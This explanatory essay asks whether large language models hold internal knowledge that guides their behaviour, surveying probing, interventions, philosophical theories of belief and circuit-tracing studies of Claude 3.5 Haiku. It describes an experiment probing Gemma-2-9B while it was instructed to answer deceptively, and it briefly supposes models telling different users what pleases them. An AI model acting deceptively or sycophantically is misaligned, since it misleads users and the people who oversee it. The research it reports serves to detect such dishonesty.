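# Whether large language models have internal knowledge that their behaviour reliably expresses

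## What the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on vast amounts of human writing, and the finished model can answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what explains these abilities. Some think a model contains knowledge of the world and expresses it in its answers. Others think it produces the words a knowledgeable person would, but contains nothing that should be called knowledge. The dispute has become partly experimental, because researchers can now read and change the numbers a model computes while producing an answer.

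When someone types "The Eiffel Tower is in", a language model can continue with "Paris". If a person said this, we would call it knowledge, because the person learned the fact, still has it the next day, and would rely on it when buying a train ticket. The model's "Paris" might come from something comparable. It might also come only from the two names often appearing close together in the training text, in which case an unusual wording could produce another city. The output is the same either way, so the question is what would have to be true inside the model for "Paris" to express knowledge.

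### From text to an answer

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In the description that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give to students, each layer takes the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back:

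$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of numbers for one token after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is that layer's computation. These lists are the model's activations, or hidden states. By the last layer, the activations at the word "in" must contain the information that makes "Paris" a likely continuation.

The model then converts the final activations into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. "Paris" might get 14 and "Rome" 11. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the program draws a token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the whole process. Because the draw is random, the same activations that usually produce "Paris" can occasionally produce "Rome".

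The difference between two logits is called a logit margin, and in this example it is 3. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a margin of 3 makes "Paris" about twenty times as probable as "Rome" ($e^3 \approx 20$). Margins are useful in experiments because they can change even when the answer doesn't. If some change to the model shrinks the margin from 3 to 0.5, "Paris" is still the most probable answer, but the change has clearly affected something that matters to the answer.

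A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict some property. For example, a researcher might record the activations for a thousand true and a thousand false statements, train a probe on them, and check whether it sorts new statements correctly. A common measure of a probe's performance is its AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. In the example from Google's explanation for developers, a spam filter with an AUC of 1.0 always gives a random spam email a higher spam score than a random legitimate one, while a coin flip has an AUC of 0.5.

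An intervention is a direct change to a model's activations or weights, made to see its effect. For example, a researcher runs a model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and on one about the Colosseum, then copies some activations from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. If the model's answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activations help determine which city it names.

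### Is the state there, does it last, does it drive behaviour?

Intrinsic cognition means inner states that carry information about the world, stay stable across prompts and contexts, and help cause the model's behaviour. Mimicry means producing the same outputs as a knower without the inner states that would make those outputs expressions of knowledge.

This definition requires neither consciousness nor what philosophers, after John Searle, call intrinsic intentionality, the property of being about something in its own right. A road map is about a city only because people read it that way, and Searle held that the symbols in a computer are like the map while human thoughts are not. In his best-known argument, someone who cannot read Chinese sits in a room with a rule book that tells them which characters to send out in reply to which. Their replies are fluent, but they understand none of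 them. Experiments on language models cannot settle this argument, because Searle assumes from the start that the room passes every behavioural test. Even proof that some inner state causes a model's answers would change little, since the rule book causes the answers in the room.

Intrinsic cognition, by contrast, can be tested experimentally by asking whether a model has the internal state, whether the state lasts, and whether it drives behaviour. A model could meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others, and philosophers add further conditions before they call such a state a belief.

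A story from child psychology shows what evidence each question needs. Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and while he is out someone moves it to a green one. The model is asked where Maxi will look. "Blue" is correct, but van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model can also give that answer because it saw the test and its answer in training. A researcher can test whether the state is there by training a probe to predict where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. The researcher can test whether the state lasts by rewording the story, or placing it in a longer text, and checking both the probe and the answer again. The textbook cites experiments by Bortoletto and colleagues in which the models' representation of the true situation stayed fairly steady under this check, while their representation of a character's belief shifted with changes of wording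 that should have made no difference. The researcher can test whether the state drives behaviour by changing the encoded belief from blue to green and checking whether the answer changes to match.

That last kind of evidence is the strongest, but there is little of it in the textbook's survey. It requires access to a model's weights, so most of the work is limited to small models and narrow tasks.

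### Competence and performance

Wrong answers are as hard to interpret as right ones, a problem linguists met long before language models existed. Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of it in concrete situations. People who know their grammar still make false starts and change their plan halfway through a sentence. Chomsky added that speakers can be mistaken about their own knowledge, so a grammar should describe what they know, not what they would report. He called this knowledge "intrinsic competence", and "intrinsic" has much the same sense in "intrinsic cognition".

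Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, drawing on studies of infants and chimpanzees. Infants stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air than at one in which it rests on a surface, which shows that they expect unsupported objects to fall. Their poor motor control hides this expectation when they drop their toys. The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this may be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. In both cases the researchers removed the suspected obstacle before drawing a conclusion. Firestone treats these questions as separate from whether machines are "minded"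 in some deeper sense.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) distinguishes performance from competence. A student who cheats on a test succeeds without competence, while one who panics fails despite having it. To avoid assuming that a machine can know things, the paper defines both terms without referring to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

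They complain that people who study language models often check whether a model succeeded without the ability being tested, but hardly ever whether it failed despite having it. They call this anthropocentric bias, and it takes two forms. The first is to treat every failure as a missing ability. They cite an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation a variable number of times before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars, and who needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The weights and the question were the same throughout, so anyone who had stopped the test early would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability. The second form is to dismiss a method because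 people do not use it. A model that looked up memorised sums in a giant table would not be competent at addition, but one with a general procedure would be, even if the procedure were unlike any that people use.

The weak spot in this account is the phrase "ideal conditions", because with enough ingenuity one can blame almost any failure on an obstacle. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse on letter-string puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?) when the alphabet was scrambled, and took this as a sign that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which those models did badly without tools. Test scores alone can't settle whether counting is an obstacle to the analogy or part of it. Millière and Rathkopf themselves recommend looking inside the model.

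In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) ran an early experiment on the gap between competence and performance in models. The models they tested date from 2022 or before, but the design is still instructive. They measured the same linguistic knowledge in two ways. For the direct measurement, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to paired sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". For the prompted measurement, they showed the model both sentences, asked which was better English, and compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". Prompting also requires the model to report on the grammatical pattern, in addition to having it.

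Hu and Levy tested six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, on predicting words, judging plausibility (did the archer release an arrow or an interview?) and grammar. The direct measure did best with few exceptions, some of them among the larger models. The correlation between the two measures weakened as the questions became less like next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a failed prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. They proposed that if models have any competence, it is most naturally found in the probabilities they assign to sentences.

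Roni Katzir, whom Hu and Levy quote, argues that the distinction does not apply to language models because their behaviour directly reflects their competence. His reason is that a person who stumbles over a sentence can recover with more time, whereas a model performs a fixed calculation that extra time would not change. Hu and Levy reply that information can be present in the probabilities a model assigns to sentences and still be inaccessible when the model is asked about them. Their data fit that reply but leave the size of the gap uncertain, because they tried only three styles of prompt, gave no worked examples and tested no chat models.

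*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) examined the activations inside models of seven to eight billion parameters. On syntax, probes trained on the activations scored 97%, while prompting scored 56.1%. Sentence probabilities scored in between, and the researchers inferred that these too can understate competence. However, they trained the probes on labelled examples of good and bad sentences, whereas the models had to answer the prompts without such examples. They did correct for what a probe can achieve on random vectors, so the 97% is not just an artefact. But it is evidence that an outside observer can extract the distinction from the activations, and calling it the model's own competence assumes that the model can extract it too.

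### Decodable and used

Information is decodable if an observer can read it from a model's activations. It is used if changing it changes what the model does. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives several reasons why decodability does not guarantee use. A probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the property being tested, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech. Later layers may never use the property. A sufficiently powerful probe can also score well by fitting noise. The same problem arises with brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the category of a seen object was decodable across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people sorted the objects.

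Information can also survive almost to the end and go missing at the final choice. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) has a neat toy case. Imagine a model that always picks the same one of two answers, while the logit of the other answer varies exactly with which one is correct. A probe on the activations will be right on every one of the model's errors, and so will anybody who looks at the logits. Write $C$ for the correct answer, $A$ for the final activations, $L$ for the logits and $P$ for the answer the model picks. Then

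$$H(C \mid A) \le H(C \mid L) \le H(C \mid P),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the correct answer. It can stay level or grow from one stage to the next, and in the toy case all the growth comes at the last stage. So when a probe beats a model's answers, it does not follow that the model lost the information before scoring its options. To show that, one has to compare the probe with the logits.

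In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much of what a truth probe picks up a model uses. They studied Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while it judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. They broke the model's activations down into 16,384 components, or features, with a sparse autoencoder, a second network built for that purpose. They then ranked the features by how heavily the probe weighted them and, separately, by how strongly the margin between "True" and "False" responded to them. The top hundred of each ranking had only twelve features in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on the probe's list and 1% for random features.

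The contrast is smaller than those figures suggest. When the team ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12% of the answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The model kept giving valid answers throughout, so the flips were not a sign of general damage. They were not a return to honesty either, since in one set of 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way.

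Activations can also affect a model's answer even when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the tokens for the objects, yet swapping those tokens' activations flipped the answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these tokens, but swapping their activations no longer affected the answer.

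A model's internal knowledge and its behaviour can also agree. A clear example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It saw only sequences of moves, never a board or the rules. Probes recovered the position of the pieces from its activations, and when the researchers edited this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board and not on the real one. Because the probes were fairly complex, there was initially a concern that they had computed the board themselves. Nanda and colleagues removed this concern by showing that a linear probe is enough if the pieces are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

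Interventions also need careful interpretation. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered the truth perfectly, yet pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction in small doses changed none of its answers in a thousand trials per dose. This does not establish that the model makes no use of the state the probe found. The model was already giving no truthful answers in that setting, so the test could have detected only an increase in truthful answers, and the doses may have been too small to produce one.

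A positive result is also ambiguous, as Hu and colleagues illustrate with zebra finches. If researchers suddenly silence a certain region of the bird's brain, its song breaks down at once. If they destroy the region permanently, the song gets worse for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream, so the breakdown was a poor guide to what the region itself contributes. Similarly, when an experimenter deletes one component of a language model, later components partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input. So if an answer changes under intervention, it depends on the altered state in some way, but the change doesn't show what the state does. If the answer stays the same, later components may have compensated for the intervention.

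## Philosophical tests for telling knowledge from mimicry

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses perfectly by looking up its replies. Its builders write and store every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that Block meant it as a counterexample to the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if its conversation passes for a human's. This machine would pass, but all the intelligence in its replies would come from the people who wrote them.

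Nobody could build such a lookup table. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, a hundred-word conversation could go in $10^{100}$ ways, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. If two machines can behave identically even though one just looks up its replies in a table, then intelligence depends partly on how a machine produces its behaviour, and no purely behavioural test is conclusive.

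Each entry in the table is permanent and causes a reply, but it serves only one conversation, so nothing in the machine carries a fact from one prompt to another. If someone changes "Paris" to "Rome" in one entry about the Eiffel Tower, that reply changes, but millions of others that depend on the tower's location stay the same, including those about which Métro line to take. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, editing the internal board changed the model's predictions to fit the new position. Experiments can therefore look for a single state that underlies many answers.

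### What the new proofs rule out

Language models are not tables of this kind. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes a trained model as an approximation to the probabilities of language in context. Models memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that this capacity is limited and that models produce text found nowhere in their training data.

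The AI proofs of 2026 are stronger evidence against copying, because some of them settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades and so had no existing proof to copy.

Such a proof doesn't show how the model found it. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who accepts that models produce new things but holds that they succeed only on problems close to their training examples. A proof of a long-open problem is evidence against that view but doesn't refute it, since the proof might combine familiar techniques in a new way. A proof is also a single output, and a system that generated thousands of attempts and kept the one that passed an automatic check could produce a valid proof without holding the theorem to be true. Nor does a proof show whether the model would rely on the theorem in a different conversation.

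Researchers have to look inside a system to find out how it reaches its answers. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorised its training examples, getting all of them right but failing on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method that places the numbers on a circle and adds them there. It then lost the memorised answers. Tests on the training examples alone would not have revealed this change.

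### Three accounts of belief

Most philosophers think that knowing something involves believing it, and they disagree about what believing requires.

Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote them. The system's internal workings don't directly matter. Goldstein and Levinstein think coding agents fit this account quite naturally. For example, if an agent splits a task into parts, writes code, runs tests and revises its plan when they fail, we can say that it believes the bug is in a certain file and wants to fix it. Lederman and Mahowald, whom Millière and Buckner discuss, came to interpretationism through a puzzle about names. A model can invent a name for part of a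 picture it has just drawn in text characters. It can't have inherited that name's meaning from its training text, so it seems to need an intention to refer to that part of the picture. Lederman and Mahowald propose that if beliefs and intentions give the most tractable explanation of what the model does, it has them.

A small change in a prompt can change a model's behaviour so much that no single set of beliefs explains it. Goldstein and Levinstein call this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent whose beliefs last only as long as the chat, or the model might have steady beliefs but say different things to please different users. The second reply needs independent support, because some hidden goal can be found to fit almost any set of answers. It is also unclear whether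 the beliefs would belong to the model or to a character it is playing.

For representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that different theories place on representation:

- The state carries information about the world.
- It helps cause the system's outputs.
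- Its effects follow familiar patterns of reasoning.
- Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents.
- It arose through some process of selection, as evolved traits do.

They argue that language models meet all five. They illustrate the causal condition with the words "I ate these", after which "apples" is more probable than "apple". If a researcher edits the model's representation of "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more probable, the model was using that representation. For the structural condition, they cite Patel and Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 examples that paired names of reds with numerical colour codes. GPT-3 could then match names to codes for blues. It had processed only text, but its colour words apparently stood in some of the same relations to one another as the colours do.

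Even so, Goldstein and Levinstein conclude only that models have representations. Belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those inconclusive.

Millière and Buckner add that a genuine representation must be capable of being wrong. A cell in a frog's brain might fire at flies and occasionally at bees. If it represents whatever makes it fire, it represents "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. The usual solution is to ask what evolution, or training, selected the state to detect. They also describe how to test for misrepresentation when a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. The researcher checks whether a probe reads the subject as plural at that point, then changes the activations to encode a singular subject. If the model now writes a singular verb, the error probably came from misrepresenting the subject. The same procedure could in principle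 show that a false answer came from a false belief, which would be much better evidence of belief than a correct answer.

Dispositionalists say that to believe something is to be disposed to behave as if it were true. In Eric Schwitzgebel's version, the relevant dispositions include feelings and inferences as well as actions, and someone who has only some of them may be somewhere between believing and not believing. A model would be in between if it answered "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, but booked a visitor to the tower on a flight to Rome. To fully believe a fact on this account, a model must use it in advice, plans and inferences as well as in direct answers. If models have no feelings, they can have only some of the dispositions Schwitzgebel describes, however well they behave.

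### Can conversation alone justify the word "believes"?

Shanahan (2022) argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* that a bare model doesn't "really" know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. At most it "knows" which words tend to follow which. He argued that putting the model inside a simple question-answering program doesn't give it beliefs either, because the program can't use "true" and "false" in all the ways and contexts that people do.

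Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that the first argument confuses what a system's training rewarded with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans ended up tracking the truth in at least some areas. Similarly, tracking the truth may help a model predict text. Millière and Buckner call this confusion the "redescription fallacy" and note that chatbots get further training that rewards more than prediction.

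Shanahan's second argument is better, but it is about a simple question-answering program. A coding agent can announce a fix, run the tests and withdraw the announcement if they fail, so it has at least one way to check a statement against something outside the conversation. This gives it only a narrow use of "true" and "false", but that is more than Shanahan's program had.

Cappelen and Dever argue for full attribution, and their argument doesn't require looking inside the model. In Millière and Buckner's summary, it starts from how people ordinarily recognise what others are doing. People reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and they apply the same practice to chatbots, meaning it literally. Answering only makes sense if the answerer has beliefs and intentions, so anyone who grants that ChatGPT answers questions has reason to grant that it has beliefs and intentions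 too.

Block's machine raises a difficulty for this argument because it also answers questions by everyday standards. Most people would presumably withdraw that description, or at least stop inferring beliefs from it, once they learned that the answers come from a lookup table. If so, conversation gives us reason to presume that a system has beliefs, but facts about its mechanism can overturn that presumption. Lin is more cautious, describing what models can reliably do without treating a fluent style as evidence of beliefs.

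### Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria

The ordinary ways of measuring belief work badly on models. Economists measure people's confidence by offering them bets, but a model can't collect winnings and may have no desire for them. The probabilities a model assigns to words are also a poor guide. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", it might divide its probability among "Paris", "France" and "the" without being unsure where the tower is. Keeling and Street, whom Millière and Buckner cite, think degrees of belief can't be read from a model's outputs because the probability of some words is different from confidence in a claim.

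Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks claims as true or false. They propose four criteria for calling such a state belief-like, and it can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

To pass the accuracy test, an internal state should be right about settled facts that the model can be expected to know. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that appeared to find such a state, but the statements they used contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

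**Coherence.** The state should assign the same truth value to sentences that mean the same thing, and opposite truth values to a sentence and its denial. It fails if it represents "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "The dog is to the left of the cup" as false. Coherence alone is not enough to identify a belief, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as one that tracked the truth.

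**Uniformity.** The same way of decoding the state should work across subjects. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activations that separated true from false could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against a single representation of truth. They also call this criterion pragmatic, because researchers have little use for a state they must decode differently for every subject. A model could fail it and still track the truth in different ways for different subjects.

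The **use** criterion is that the model should rely on the internal state when it produces its output. Suppose a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, then asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If the model still recommends the umbrella for the same reason, it is probably not using that state. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that there is no general test for use, because an honest system and a deceptive one would behave quite differently even though both would do better with true beliefs.

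They leave open whether a belief must also last. Intrinsic cognition must, so a state could meet all four criteria at one moment and still not qualify as intrinsic cognition.

### Broersen's argument that chatbots don't use what they know

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, argues that models will fail a version of the use criterion however long developers train them. He calls the knowledge that a chatbot can state its declarative knowledge, and claims that this never guides its conversation. His main example is a chatbot that recites the rules of chess perfectly and then makes an illegal move. He also got a chatbot to agree that it should comply with users' special requests, and then asked it to stop replying, which it could not do. His argument goes roughly like this:

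1. We can take what a chatbot states about the world at face value, as its declarative knowledge.
2. A system bases its behaviour on its knowledge only if different knowledge would most likely have produced different behaviour.
3. Someone could train a token predictor on texts that contradict their own practice, such as chess books that state the wrong rules but report legal games. It would state the wrong rules, play legal moves and detect no conflict.
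4. So token prediction provides no mechanism by which stated knowledge guides behaviour. Where the two agree in existing chatbots, this is because they agreed in the humans who wrote the training texts.
5. More training can strengthen this correlation but cannot turn it into a causal connection.
6. Therefore chatbots do not base their behaviour on their declarative knowledge, and more training will not fix this.

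The step from 3 to 4 is the weakest. Broersen did not train such a model, but even if it behaved as he predicts, that would show that token prediction can produce a disconnected system, not that it always does. In ordinary texts the rules and the games mostly agree, and a model might predict both more efficiently with one internal state than with two.

The argument would also lead to false conclusions about people. A child who learns English at home and is taught false grammar rules at school might recite those rules in flawless English, but nobody would conclude that she never acts on anything she knows. Broersen replies to such comparisons that people who notice a contradiction repair it by changing what they do or what they think, whereas a chatbot apologises because it was trained to. That difference would be important, but it is another claim about what happens inside the model. He supports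 it mainly by citing the design of token prediction, and so assumes what the argument was supposed to show.

The chess example has its own problem, because a chatbot can make an illegal move while applying the rules correctly. When it plays from a list of moves, it has to keep track of the board, much like a person playing blindfold. If it loses track of a bishop, it can apply the rules to the wrong position. One could check this by showing it the full board before every move and seeing whether the illegal moves stop.

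Broersen weakens his conclusion in a footnote, where he admits that when developers put instructions in a prompt, the model's behaviour does depend on the declarative knowledge in those instructions. He adds that this creates new disconnects, because the model now has to reconcile its instructions with everything else it learned. But a model that writes out the rules of chess before choosing a move has put them into its own context, where by his account they can affect what it does. So "never" is too strong, but the more interesting claim remains that knowledge stored in a model's weights does not guide behaviour unless something first puts it into words. Researchers can test that by changing what a model has learned about a fact, leaving the fact out of the prompt, and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

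### The mimicry trap

Broersen describes a mechanism that he thinks is missing, but Gilestro complains in *The Mimicry Trap* that many sceptics do not say what they are looking for. He defines the trap as having three parts: a prior conviction that some kind of thing cannot have a mental capacity, behaviour that would count as evidence of that capacity in anything else, and a way to redescribe the behaviour as imitation and so keep the conviction.

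Gilestro, who studies insect cognition, finds the same pattern in research on animals. In an experiment by Loukola and colleagues, bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When tested without the demonstrator, the bees rolled the closest ball, although the demonstrator had moved a more distant one. Bees that were only copying would have rolled the distant ball, so these bees had learned something about the task. According to Gilestro, sceptics responded to findings like this by insisting that insects are reflexive and that simple rules must explain their behaviour.

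His remedy is a "concession test", which requires sceptics to say in advance what result would make them concede that a model is doing more than mimicry. The result must be measurable and must count equally as evidence in a human or an animal. Searle cannot pass the test because his Chinese room produces the right behaviour by stipulation, though he could fairly answer that he was not making an empirical prediction. Broersen does better because he accepts that a stored pattern could in principle cause the right behaviour through some mechanism. Finding that mechanism should therefore persuade him, although improved behaviour would not.

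Gilestro treats objections to how a system works, rather than to what it does, as a warning sign, although he allows that a particular objection of this kind can be valid. The sceptic's best reply is that Block's machine, which works from a lookup table, shows such an objection can be decisive. People who deny that the machine understands anything are not showing prejudice, and they have good reason to ask whether a language model resembles a lookup table.

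Such a sceptic can also pass the concession test. They could agree to concede if changing one internal state that supposedly holds a fact makes the model's answers, advice and plans all change to match, while unrelated behaviour stays the same. This result is measurable and can be specified in advance. Block's machine would fail to meet the same standard, but people can meet it, since someone who hears that a museum has moved will give different directions and catch a different bus.

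### A kind of knowledge that fits models

The philosopher L. A. Paul questions whether human knowledge is the right standard. In *From task structures to world models* (2023), Yildirim and Paul grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities. They contrast it with the "worldly knowledge" of people and ask how far instrumental knowledge can include structured models of the world. They expect language models to acquire worldly knowledge by degrees, depending on the trade-off between world models and the demands of the task. In a 2024 lecture, *What Does a Large Language Model Know?*, Paul suggested that we can think of a language model as realising a certain type of mind, with its own type of knowledge.

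Othello-GPT shows why it helps to treat knowledge as a matter of degree. Li and colleagues trained it without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and it did equally well on those games. Their probes misread the state of a square only 1.7% of the time. But later work suggested that the model derives its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules, some of which conflict, rather than a few general principles. The model represents the board, but its grasp of the game is patchier than the term "world model" suggests.

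Instrumental knowledge alone cannot separate knowledge from mimicry, because Block's machine has every conversational ability. A proposal in Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) may do better. Budding considers whether models have tacit knowledge, which a network can have without containing explicit rules. She treats it as a potential causal structure that explains the network's behaviour, and points out that if researchers could identify such knowledge, they might change the behaviour by overwriting it. This proposal is close to the test that Block's machine fails.

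The table lists results that should move each position, in either direction.

| Position | Would support knowledge or belief | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | One set of beliefs and goals explains a model's actions across many differently worded tasks | Each rewording requires a new set of beliefs and goals |
| Representationalism | Editing a state that encodes a fact changes behaviour to match | A probe can read the fact, but well-designed edits to it never affect behaviour |
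| Dispositionalism | The fact shows up in advice, plans and inferences | The fact shows up only in answers to direct questions |
| The four criteria | One decoding method survives negation, paraphrase and a change of subject, and the model uses what it decodes | The method works only on sentences like those used to develop it |
| Shanahan's caution | A system checks its statements against the world and corrects them in many settings | It goes on making a statement after its own checks have shown it to be false |
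| Full attribution from conversation | Already satisfied by ordinary question answering | The answers turn out to come from something like Block's table |
| The disconnect argument | Changing a learned rule changes conduct when the prompt does not mention the rule | The model states the new rule and goes on acting on the old one |
| Instrumental and worldly knowledge | Abilities depend on a structured model of the world that also works in unfamiliar cases | Abilities depend on separate rules that fail outside familiar cases |

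## Tracing the steps behind an answer

A probe finds only what a researcher has thought to look for. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., March 2025), a study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a more open-ended method. The study traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered individual prompts, then altered some of those steps to see whether the answers changed to match. Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time, not a toy network.

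### How an attribution graph works

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them take part in several unrelated computations. The solution, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail, is to study a more readable copy of the model, called a replacement model. The procedure goes like this:

1. The researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's neurons from 30 million new components, called features. Only about 235 of them are active at a typical token, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers that end in 6.
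2. They run a prompt, record which features are active, and calculate how much each one contributes to later features and to the next word.
3. They discard whatever contributes little. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and costs about a fifth of the explanation.
4. They label the remaining features and group related ones by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.
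5. They change a group of features in the original model and check whether the later steps and the answer change as the graph predicts.

The contribution of a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active $s$ is on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. These contributions add up to the total input of $t$, but only because the researchers hold part of the model fixed. They copy its attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point. They do not try to explain these patterns, so the graph can leave out the most interesting step. When Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

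The copy is also imperfect. Its normalised reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7%, where 0 would be perfect. The researchers correct for this error on each prompt by adding "error nodes", which have no interpretation. Without such corrections, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. So their examples can show that a mechanism exists in Haiku, but not how often it operates. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that other groups have since rebuilt the method for small open models such as Gemma-2-2B.

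### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The attribution graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", but the Dallas features also connected directly to "Austin".

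The researchers first suppressed one group of features at a time. With the Dallas features suppressed, Haiku named other state capitals. With the "say a capital" features suppressed, it produced words that weren't capitals. Then, to change the middle step, they gave Haiku the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas, noted which features represented California, and put those features into the Dallas prompt in place of the Texas ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento".

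That answer is hard to explain without a middle step. The prompt still said Dallas, and nothing in it mentioned California or Sacramento. If Haiku had only been completing a memorised sentence, removing Texas might have spoiled the answer, but it would not have changed it to the capital of whichever state the researchers put in. Swaps with other places also worked, although the researchers had to intervene more strongly for places that weren't US states.

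The post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows, in a toy model whose workings the experimenters knew, that this kind of replacement can represent a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts. This objection matters less in the Dallas case than elsewhere, because such a bias would hide intermediate steps, but the graph showed one and the swap confirmed it in the original model.

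### Planning a rhyme before writing the line

When Lindsey and colleagues gave the language model Haiku a first line of verse ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line, because language models write one token at a time.

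When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. After a first line about the moon's gentle light in another poem, Haiku had written "Illuminating the peaceful night". When the researchers inserted features for "green" at the line break there, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

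The timing is the best evidence that this was a plan. In the "rabbit" poem, the same change had an effect only when made at the line break, not at later words, and the planned word influenced the words leading up to it, such as "like". A model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would have shown the opposite pattern. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the replacement model lacks features for some of the words Haiku plans.

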